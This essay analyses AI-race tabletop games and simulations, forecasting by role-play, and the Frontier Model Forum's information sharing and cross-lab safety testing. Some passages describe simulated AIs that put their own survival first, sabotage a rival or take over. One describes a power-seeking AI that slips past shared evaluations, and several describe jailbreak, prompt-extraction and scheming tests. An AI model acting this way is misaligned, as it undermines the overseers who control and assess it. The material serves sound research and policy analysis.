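Avin and colleagues noticed some patterns in a small number of early games with structured rules. Players reached agreements more easily when they leaned towards cooperation, when cooperation began early and kept growing, or when everyone recognised a common threat. The threat might be an unsafe technology close to completion, or a major accident that had already happened. Teams could then sometimes excuse earlier spying, sabotage or poaching of staff. Even so, players in almost all of those games kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare.

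The 43 later games led the facilitators to similar conclusions. They think the best chance is to recognise the problem early, build trust over years, and then make agreements with rigorous verification that covers both states and companies. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting only halfway through. This often helped but didn't guarantee a good ending, and the facilitators suspect that some of these teams only wanted soft power.

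The games support verification less than they appear to. The rules of the defection check make cheating harder under verification, so its results aren't evidence that inspections work. The games do offer some evidence on whether players want inspections. Teams rarely prioritized policies for auditing the companies that were pursuing RTAI, even though deception was common.

The facilitators also came to believe that a treaty needs to protect the side that loses the race. Trailing states sometimes attacked the leader because they feared that its RTAI would permanently impose its values on them. A guarantee that each state would keep its autonomy made waiting less dangerous. In a race model, such a guarantee raises the value of second place, which reduces the gain from cheating. But the winner could break the guarantee once it had RTAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that preventing this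 would take technical measures built into the AI systems and closer cooperation on sensitive technology than states have ever achieved.

Secrecy and theft both hurt agreements. Stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, and the victims often found out late. In the late game, one side frequently led in cyber power while the other led in AI research, so a successful theft on the last turn could change the race at once. Theft could succeed even when companies and their government had pooled their defences, because the result depended on dice. A party can also obey a pause that restricts only research and still steal a rival's most advanced system. The facilitators found that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this may be because other teams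 can see military forces grow, while a team can often build cyber power in private.

A change of American president also threatened agreements. The game holds a US election every two rounds, decided by a dice roll after the facilitator considers conditions such as unemployment and foreign interference. A game lasts four to six rounds, so a treaty from the first round will normally face at least one election, and often two. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new government usually broke with the earlier strategy, and other states could no longer rely on American agreements. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions "are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". The size of the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president, and the facilitators saw that even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of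 different parties. The finding may partly reflect what the players expected of Republicans.

Teams that started negotiating as a rival neared RTAI had little time. A round takes about 30 minutes, and they had to settle the limits, the checks and the treatment of the losing side in part of that. Players often opened these late talks when they portrayed the American and Chinese leaders more realistically. The talks usually failed, and when they did produce a hasty agreement, defections often led to cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. Some teams kept their safety research private and others lacked the time or skill to apply what was public, so nobody could be sure how safe a rival's system was, which added to the instability. The facilitators concluded that coordination on safety research has to start before the last moment, and that agreements to share it are worthwhile even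 if some parties contribute less than others.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to the game, based on newer research into governing advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their analysis. The excluded games could help show why agreements were so rare. In the 43 games, players on government teams often struggled to invent effective regulations, and a set of worked-out policies might make agreements and inspections easier to propose. Nobody appears to have published results from the policy-tree games. CSER has promised academic publications based on surveys of players before and after the game, observation during play and facilitators' assessments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention a separate study with surveys and interviews, but it measures how the game influences its players, not how long their agreements last.

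## The AI Futures Project exercises and the games adapted from them

Players in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, which is built around its AI 2027 scenario, have months of imagined time to build trust, compared with ten years or more in Intelligence Rising. One reported game began about nine months before superintelligence. If its turns covered one to three months each, as they did in the Montréal session, the players had three to nine turns to propose a pause, agree on inspections and respond to any cheating.

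Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now heads the project, was running a version of the exercise in November 2024, before the scenario came out. About a dozen people took part in the session that Adler joined. Their roles included the US President and the President's chief of staff, and one player represented everyone working on AI safety. In other sessions, players also represent China, Europe and the frontier AI companies.

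The Montréal session had only one leading AI company. Other sessions have several, but they aren't equally advanced in the AI 2027 scenario, where a fictional company called OpenBrain leads and the AI Futures Project imagines its rivals three to nine months behind. In a game that opens nine months before superintelligence, a rival nine months behind and moving at the same speed would reach OpenBrain's starting point only when OpenBrain reached superintelligence. OpenBrain would have little reason to sign a pact with that company, though it might want one with a rival three months behind.

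The AI player draws its goals at the start, and they may be aligned with human interests, misaligned or a mixture. Adler's dice produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. The AI player can stop or speed up development regardless of what the companies have agreed. In one game, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build much more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, the American AI wouldn't work on new capabilities until people it trusted ran the laboratories, although it was willing to sabotage China's progress. Development slowed in both games without a pact among the developers.

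### Two games about an international pause

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan for delaying superintelligence to 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) presented as a call to slow everything down. The project's *AI 2040* describes this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

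In the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States proposes joint regulation of AI and China accepts. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training models there, under a capability cap that both governments raise at the same rate. The companies make no agreement with each other, so Plan A is a treaty between states and a government rule for developers. It still depends on the kind of verification that a strict safety pact would need.

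One participant has described two AI Futures games that test this idea from opposite sides. Both ran under the Chatham House Rule, so the participant didn't reveal which role they played or who else was there.

In a game close to Plan A, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily.

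In "Optimal China", China had the worried and competent government. It regarded both human extinction and American dominance in AI as unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts would. China couldn't bring about a pause, and the AIs won easily.

The participant attributes the difference to what each side could expect without a deal. The United States had more computing power and would probably win the race if it accepted some risk of an AI takeover. China would probably lose, so almost any deal that gave it a share of the future was an improvement, and it had good reason to accept a pause when the United States offered one. In proposing a pause itself, China was asking the United States to give up its lead for little in return.

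An invented example shows why a leader has less to gain from a pause than a follower. Suppose winning the race is worth 100, the leader has a 90% chance of winning, and racing carries a 30% risk that the AIs take over and leave everyone with nothing. The leader expects 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63 from racing, and the follower expects 7. A pause that cuts the takeover risk to 5% and splits the prize evenly gives each side an expected 47.5. That is nearly seven times what the follower expects from racing, but less than the leader expects. The leader would accept an even split only if it thought the takeover risk from racing was above about 47%.

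The follower could improve the bargain by offering the leader two-thirds of the prize. The leader would then do slightly better than by racing, and the follower would still get about 32. But a leader that saw no danger in racing would expect 90 from it and would want at least nine-tenths of the prize, leaving the follower little more than it expects from losing. Each side would also have to believe that the other would respect the split once the pause ended.

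The lesson is that a proposal to pause is more persuasive from the leader than from a follower. The two games don't quite isolate that effect, because the leader in the Plan A game was also worried about takeover risk, while the leader and its main company in "Optimal China" didn't care much about it. A follower that proposed a pause to a worried leader might well have succeeded. The AIs' goals also came from a random draw, and the participant doesn't compare the draws in the two games. All this is one person's account, and Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively in "Optimal China" by pushing for a deal earlier.

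The late start probably hurt China as well. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Players who begin nine months before superintelligence can't finish it in time unless they pause first and rely on cruder checks. The AI Futures Project estimates that the finished system would cover 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better algorithms would shorten that period, so the plan treats the pause as temporary. It cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, as a warning that such agreements can be short-lived.

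The same arithmetic applies between companies. In "Optimal China", one company had about a fifth of the world's AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. A pause among the other companies at that point would have covered less than half of the AIs and extended the leader's advantage.

"Optimal China" also exposed a weakness in shared evaluation. The AI wanted power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies missed the problem because they tested mainly for flagrantly harmful actions, which this AI wouldn't have taken anyway. Running the same tests on each other's models would have falsely reassured everyone. The participant knows of no good real-world test for power-seeking or dangerous persuasion skills.

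### Agreements between company players

Several other published accounts come from games in which companies had their own players. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, describes playing OpenAI in Kokotajlo's exercise at The Curve, an AI conference. In September 2025 the charity Sentient Futures ran AGI x Animals, an adaptation of the AI 2027 exercise, for 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (2026) reviews a Berkeley trial of The Endgame, a separate game by D. Scott Phoenix, with about 40 players.

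| Game | Who proposed a pause? | Did the others accept? | Did it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The game close to Plan A | The US government | Yes | Yes |
| "Optimal China" | China | No | There was no agreement |
| The Curve | Not reported | Yes, near the end | It was too loose to work |
| AGI x Animals | Not reported | Yes | No, it soon collapsed |
| Adler's session | No pause mentioned | – | – |
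| The Endgame | No pause mentioned | – | – |

Three of the four proposals led to a pause, and one pause held. These results can't show how often pacts survive, because nobody has published a list of all the games and people may be more likely to write about those with striking endings. None of these accounts describes a pact that rival companies made with each other. Adler's LessWrong post describes the setup and ends soon after the dice roll, so it is weak evidence of what the companies in that session did later.

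Company pacts may be rare partly because the leading American companies, once merged, have no American rival left to make a pact with. In Mowshowitz's game, the United States combined its AI projects into one, and a dice roll decided who would control it. The player who had been Sam Altman of OpenAI lost the roll and became Elon Musk. A podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, covers why so many of the games end with one person taking over the world.

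The merger didn't make the project safe. Mowshowitz thinks the game ended well only because a dice roll had given the AIs almost ideal values. The pause at the end wasn't strict enough to work, and if it had been, AIs with worse values would presumably have prevented it. Mowshowitz also saw that everyone would hand decisions over to the AIs, because others would do so anyway and win, unless they could all somehow agree not to. Such a pact would be harder to check than a limit on training, since an executive can follow an AI's advice without leaving any sign of it.

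In AGI x Animals, players represented governments, AI companies, food companies, funders and the press over four rounds lasting three hours. The scenario began in January 2029, and after the second round the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, while China built up its own chip industry and made a deal with the European Union for components. A pause agreement soon collapsed, and China began storing food for a war. Sentient Futures doesn't identify the parties to the pause or the reason it failed. The players came from animal advocacy, and the organisers wanted to test campaigning strategies. The organisers later said they would push players to spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

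In the Warsaw game, vegan employees at a leading AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and the strike worked for a while. Once the company had AGI, it no longer needed those employees, and the US government ordered it to dismiss them. This matters for verification because Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme relies partly on employees to report breaches. If AIs can do most of the research, fewer people inside a company will know about a breach, and the company will find it easier to replace those who object.

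The Endgame had separate teams for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and players could make deals. The United States and China went to war early. The game set no limit on what a team could do in a turn, so a company could release a new model just by announcing it, subject to the facilitator's judgement. Without such limits, a team can't tell how much it gives up by pausing or how much a rival gains by cheating, so it is hard to learn anything about a pause from the game. The review proposes a new version in which computing power, talent and money limit every action and each company has an executive who deals with the other companies.

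Victory conditions can discourage a pact, as in *Contrary Research Retreat*, a game that borrows OpenBrain as its leading company. Under its rules, OpenBrain wins by staying at the frontier, shipping products, avoiding nationalisation and not building something it can't control. Only the last aim gives it a reason for restraint, and a joint pause would put the first two at risk.

The only players in *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* (2026) are companies, all played by language models. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. Each turn covers a year. The companies can send each other short messages before choosing up to two of seven actions, such as buying chips, lobbying a government or reducing a competitor's influence. In dozens of three-year games, the companies cooperated more when they communicated more.

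That finding is weak evidence about pacts. The seven actions don't include signing one, and the players always tell the truth about what they do, so there was no defection to observe. The scoring may also have influenced the result. A panel of language models judges how well each company behaves, and giving this judgement more weight rewarded honest messages and restraint in buying chips. The creators want to add safety commitments that others can verify, contracts that punish defection, and games in which the companies may deceive each other. With those changes, the simulation could run the same pact hundreds of times, which no tabletop exercise can do, but it would measure how language models behave, not how executives do.

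### What officials do in RAND's exercises

RAND's exercises have no company players, so they can show what a government might do about a pact but not whether a company would join or keep one.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks the US government for support. Participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China, much as players would in a stag hunt. Nobody played China, so the runs did not show how it would respond to such an offer.

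Punishing a breach also requires knowing who committed it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of another scenario, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Developers who suspected a rival of breaking a pact could face the same difficulty, especially if the rival's AI had acted without the company's knowledge.

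The European exercises come closest to the problem of negotiating under pressure. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed and funded, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. Participants concluded that they needed international cooperation but that negotiations were too slow during the crisis. They wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly, with thresholds settled in advance. Without clear thresholds, they had spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis at all.

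The officials also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of how dangerous FlowGPT was, which might be biased. They saw public funding and government contracts as a way to make developers share more. In the second turn, a competitor released a model with equivalent abilities, few safeguards and publicly downloadable weights. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough, and even with a pact, the two companies couldn't by then have recalled the copies already in circulation.

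## What a broken pact in a game can and cannot show

Players in the reported games seldom made pacts and often broke the ones they made, partly because of the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that double-dealing is "certainly something to be expected in a zero-sum game". They also designed Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, which makes the race partly a premise of the game. They set AI progress faster than their own median forecasts to make players take rapid change seriously.

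### Rules that make pacts easy to break and easy to sign

The game's victory conditions probably matter most, because a team can't win just by keeping to a pause, while a real company that pauses still has customers and revenue.

Secrecy is also easier in the game, where the researchers doing forbidden work are imaginary and can't go to a journalist or a regulator. In a real company, many employees would have to know about a large secret training run. Spying in the game partly offsets this, since teams very often steal each other's secrets.

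Play stops around the time a team develops RTAI, and in the student experiments that Embrey and colleagues analysed, cooperation almost disappeared in the last round when players knew it was the last. Real companies normally expect to face the same competitors, courts and customers again. But if RTAI permanently settled the competition, a game with a last turn would be realistic, and breaches near the end would be a fair warning that real pacts could break too.

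The defection check is harder to defend because it raises the possibility of cheating with every party. The check is optional, so comparing agreements with and without it would give a rough idea of its effect, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not make this comparison.

Other features make a pact easier to reach in the game than in reality. The teams share a room or a set of video calls, and two or three players can commit a whole company in minutes. They have no shareholders, board or lawyers to consult, and antitrust law plays no part. The game also treats start-ups as outside events rather than players, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups were producing the best AI systems. A real pact would need more signatories, and each additional one raises the chance that someone cheats.

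Teams in the game give up little by signing a pact and can gain by breaking it, so the defection rate is a poor guide to how companies would behave. Pacts are also rare, which is more surprising given how little teams give up by signing, but teams that can't win by keeping a pact have little reason to propose one.

The finding that no team delayed deploying RTAI over safety concerns is more robust. The shared loss, the facilitators' offers and the players' own worries about AI risk should all have encouraged delay, but the pressure to deploy from rivals and the approaching end of the game was evidently stronger.

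### How well role-play predicts real conflicts

The best evidence that role-play can predict real decisions comes from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting how six real disputes had ended. In the role-plays, each student took one role and read a short description of a dispute that almost nobody recognised. The groups typically negotiated for up to an hour, then matched their decision to one on a fixed list. Other students read similar descriptions and guessed the outcome. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, of whom 21 made predictions.

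The role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists, 28% for the students who guessed, and 27% expected from picking at random. One of the six cases involved only the board of a drug company, so there was no opposing side to play. In that case the game theorists did better than the role-players, 84% to 76%.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped the drug company case and added three disputes. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for all eight.

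| Dispute | Random choice | Students guessing | Game theorists | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch artists and state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steelmaker's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
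| Iraq and Syria over river water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about one time in 256.

Role-playing seems to improve predictions because the players interact. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 students to imagine themselves as the parties in nine conflicts and predict the decisions. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, compared with 28% expected by chance. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. This favours running a game over asking one expert to imagine what rival companies would do.

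Erev, Roth and colleagues, and separately Goodwin, criticised the work, suggesting that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that the commentators' concerns didn't threaten the conclusion. Green later chose the three new disputes to resemble ones that game theorists had studied. The game theorists' accuracy on those rose to 39%, but role-play reached 63%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that any bias in the original design had favoured the game theorists. Armstrong wasn't a neutral judge, though, since four of the six sets of role-play results came from Armstrong's earlier work.

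*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of the debate, reports another objection, Bolton's argument that designing a role-play already requires game theory. The designer does settle a great deal by choosing the parties, the facts and the possible outcomes. All of Green's disputes had ended before the role-plays began, so a designer could know what had mattered, and the list of possible outcomes always included the real decision.

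### Events without precedent

Designers of AI games don't have these advantages, because nobody knows which companies will lead when RTAI arrives or what a pact would need to contain. Avin and colleagues recommend role-play here because forecasters can't extrapolate from the past. This is a good reason to try role-play, but it doesn't show that the results would be accurate. Green's disputes involved wages, takeovers and river water, and students have some idea of what a nurse or an employer wants.

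The closest case to a new kind of competition is an anecdote from Green. In 1999 New Zealand split its state electricity generator into three, and executives at a private competitor, Contact Energy, acted out how the new rivals would behave. The executives ignored the results, which contradicted their beliefs about the market. A manager later said the exercise "had already foretold the future". This is weak evidence because it relies on one manager's memory, but the players were predicting how rival companies would behave in a market that didn't yet exist.

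Green's research also measured whether parties strike, settle or go to war, not whether they keep an agreement afterwards. It therefore supports using games to study whether talks between developers would succeed, but provides no direct evidence about defection. Even in talks, players may settle too easily. Most student groups in the nurses' dispute took 45 minutes to an hour. Two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators hadn't agreed after an hour and a half, although both chose the real outcome when Green asked how the talks would have ended. Two groups are weak evidence, but company lawyers might also take longer than players.

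A single role-play is unreliable even for familiar disputes. About 38% of Green's role-plays gave the wrong outcome, including 10 of the 14 for the artists' dispute. Combining the groups' results for each dispute gave an accurate forecast in seven of the eight. The two AI Futures games about an international pause were each played only once, so neither can have the reliability that comes from combining repeated plays.

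The pace of AI progress turned out to be closer to the deliberately fast schedule in Intelligence Rising than to what the game's designers had expected. That supports the game's technology tree but gives no information about how teams treat their promises.

### What a small count proves

The published record has other weaknesses. The three Intelligence Rising facilitators helped design the game, and they admit to "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions" as a result. They are also similar in age, gender and academic background. Most players were young, educated and affluent, and came from Europe and North America. Many were less comfortable playing Chinese officials and executives than Western ones. When a Chinese team broke a treaty, its Western players were often guessing what China would do.

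Players who worry about AI may be more willing than real executives to sign a pact. They may also race because they expect a race. Only a comparison could separate these effects, and the reports include no control groups, such as matched games without secret actions.

Better records would help, but a small number of pacts would still limit what could be concluded from them. Suppose a facilitator counts 10 pacts and players break 8 of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate of breaking would run from about 44% to 97%, so players might be keeping more than half their pacts or almost none. With 80 broken pacts out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%.

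Comparisons need even more data. If players break 8 of 10 pacts without inspections and 5 of 10 with them, the difference could be chance. A gap at least this large would appear about 35% of the time even if inspections had no effect.

The calculation also assumes that the 10 pacts are independent and typical, and counting more pacts wouldn't make either assumption true. Players who have seen one betrayal may expect another, and facilitators may remember a dramatic breach more easily than a pact that held.

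### A study that would answer the question

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Bartels's classification of policy games, which includes an "alternative conditions" game that shows how decisions change when circumstances do. A study of safety pacts could use this kind of game.

The researchers would first define a pact, for example as a recorded agreement in which at least two company teams accept a stated limit or check on condition that the others do too. A breach would be any action the terms forbid, whether or not anyone discovers it. The researchers would count failed attempts separately. People who didn't know which rules applied would classify the records, and a fixed script would limit what facilitators could suggest.

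The researchers would then assign groups at random to versions of the game that differ in one rule:

- **Verification:** inspectors detect a breach 10% of the time or 60% of the time.
- **Length:** players know which turn is the last, or each turn has some chance of ending the game.
- **Secrecy:** teams can hide research, or all research is public.

The same method could test the defection check and the victory conditions.

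Such a study would be large. Suppose inspections cut the share of broken pacts from 80% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the study would need about 39 pacts under each rule, by the standard sample-size calculation. If every game began with a signed pact, that would mean 78 games. At four hours each, they would take more than 300 hours, compared with almost 200 hours for all the Intelligence Rising games in the published analysis. If teams had to negotiate the pact and only one game in five produced one, the study would need about 390 games. It would take less time to study how pacts form and how they break in separate experiments.

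No published study appears to have done this, either with people or with language models. The closest experiment with people is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 people recruited online played rival companies. The experiment had no pact and varied only the maximum private risk. The researchers suggest testing monitoring, commitment and a coordinated slowdown in later work.

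Its game could easily include a pact. Each round, a safe move earns 1 point if the rival is also safe, and an unsafe move earns 2 if the rival is also unsafe. The player who gets furthest wins 100 points, which the two share if they tie. A winner may then lose everything to a setback. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe moves get 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafe moves expect 61.2 each if the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, but only 27.2 if it is 60%. A pact is therefore worth making only when the risk is high.

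Players would still be tempted to cheat, because a player who secretly makes a single unsafe move wins the race and expects about 103 points at the 60% risk level, while the partner gets 8.6. Players currently see each other's last move, so researchers could study verification by showing that move only some of the time.

The experiment also illustrates why researchers should fix their measures in advance. Its two registered predictions were that players would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's appetite for risk would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither. The effects of falling behind and of the opponent's last move came from analyses added later, so they still need a separate test.

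### Language models as players

Language models can play hundreds of games cheaply, but their results depend heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, seven models played the same race as the human participants. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but about half of its games fitted none of the common patterns of play.

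People's games covered all eleven of those patterns, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. A hundred games by one model may therefore resemble a hundred games by one person more than single games by a hundred people.

The researchers also checked whether a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of play only 22% of the time. When they presented the same game through different stories, its unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33%. Stronger models probably track a game better, but the researchers didn't run this check on the seven models they compared with people.

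*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, describes similar differences between developers' models. It cites work by Payne and Alloui-Cros, who collected nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude adapted. It also cites a study that compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed.

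Of these studies, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to modeling a pact. In it, models play rival chief executives for an unannounced number of rounds. Its main finding is that cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody, stabilizes play. Players can promise restraint, but there is no agreed penalty for breaking their word. Stable play isn't necessarily safe, because two companies that race in every round are also stable. One version of the instructions tells each model that profit is the only measure of its performance, which builds in much the same bias as the victory conditions in a tabletop exercise.

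A defection rate from such games would describe the particular models and instructions tested. The games are more promising for comparing rules. Researchers could keep the model and the wording fixed, change only the chance of detection, and repeat the game until the difference was clear. If several different models responded similarly, the rule would be worth testing with people.

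## The Frontier Model Forum and testing of each other's models

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which players imagine as rivals in these games, announced a joint safety body called the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, 2023). Its four stated aims were to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with policymakers and academics, and support the use of AI on society's biggest problems. None of these aims limits what a member may build. Teams in Intelligence Rising set up similar joint bodies mid-game and still raced at the end.

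Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), named the same six companies in testimony to a US House subcommittee. No Chinese developer belongs, and neither does any of Elon Musk's companies, so even a pact among all the members would leave out serious competitors. But the Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can be some way behind the leaders and still qualify for membership.

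Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. If the 2025 figure came entirely from fees, the average was half a million dollars per member. Each member has one seat on the board, and four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs. People in those roles can agree on a paper about good practice but probably can't halt a training run.

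### What members undertake

According to its *Membership* page in 2024, the Frontier Model Forum required member companies to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish their guidelines for managing them, and support outside safety research. They also had to take part in the Forum's workshops and help fund its safety work for at least three years. The criterion closest to a promise of restraint was that a member had to show it had a safety review process that might lead it to delay or suspend a model's deployment.

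A company could meet that criterion with a process that had never delayed anything. It covered only deployment, so a member could train a model of any size and use it internally. The criterion is closer to a set of matching unilateral commitments than to a safety pact, because each member decides what its own review requires and no member's promise depends on what the others do.

Nothing in the Forum's published mission, criteria or agreements gives it power over a member's pace of development. Its May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds described an emerging consensus among members on when a model's biological abilities may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would go much further, triggering a joint pause.

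### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information about frontier AI:

- vulnerabilities, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards)
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or tamper with them, including who is behind the attempts and how they work
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously in dangerous ways

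Only Forum members receive the shared information, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define the scope and the legal protections, which have to keep the exchange within antitrust law.

Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum's announcements don't specify what members must report, by when, or any penalty for not doing so. A Forum brief on biological safety tests proposes that companies publish some results, share others only with trusted experts, and keep the rest private.

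The third kind of information matters most for a pact. The Forum has built a channel that members could use to send the warning that Alaga and Schuett's scheme depends on. But a member that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model doesn't have to tell anyone, and members who hear about it can carry on as before. The agreement is a loose form of shared evaluation, because it lets members exchange results but doesn't require them to.

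The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no counts, so outsiders can't tell how much the members shared or whether all six contributed. The Forum also planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still saw a need for clearer protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that companies were holding some information back.

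Forum members probably share information most willingly when withholding it would cost them money. A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum* relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange ways of detecting distillation attacks, in which an outsider trains a model on the outputs of one of their models. The post is a weak source, but the Forum did publish a brief on the subject in February 2026. Copying hurts all three companies, and cooperating against outsiders doesn't require any of them to slow down.

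### What the Forum has produced

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's output is guidance. Its *Publications* page lists four issue briefs and four technical reports for 2025, on subjects such as risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. In the first seven months of 2026, the Forum added six more briefs, a technical report on cyber risks and a research update on nuclear security.

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its four founding members set up with several philanthropies. In November 2025 it awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The fund had earlier supported the development of the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Agreeing on tests like this gives developers a common measure, which a capability cap would need.

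In November 2026 the Forum released a system for rating jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the system to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. The Forum will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December. The announcement sets no deadline for a company to fix a jailbreak with a high rating.

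### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Two members, OpenAI and Anthropic, went further in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results at the same time that August.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, which outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards because they would have interfered with the tests.

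Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic submitted an unreleased model. The exercise therefore excluded GPT-5, which OpenAI released before the results appeared. Testers using an API also see only a model's output, not its weights or how it was trained. Some of Anthropic's tests relied on writing the opening of a model's answer for it, which OpenAI's API doesn't allow outsiders to do.

OpenAI's tests of the Claude models, with its own models for comparison, gave these results:

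| Test | What OpenAI did | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping a secret | Tried to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% |
| Jailbreaks | Asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
| Factual accuracy | Asked for facts without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while o3 answered more often and made more errors |
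| Scheming | Ran 13 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

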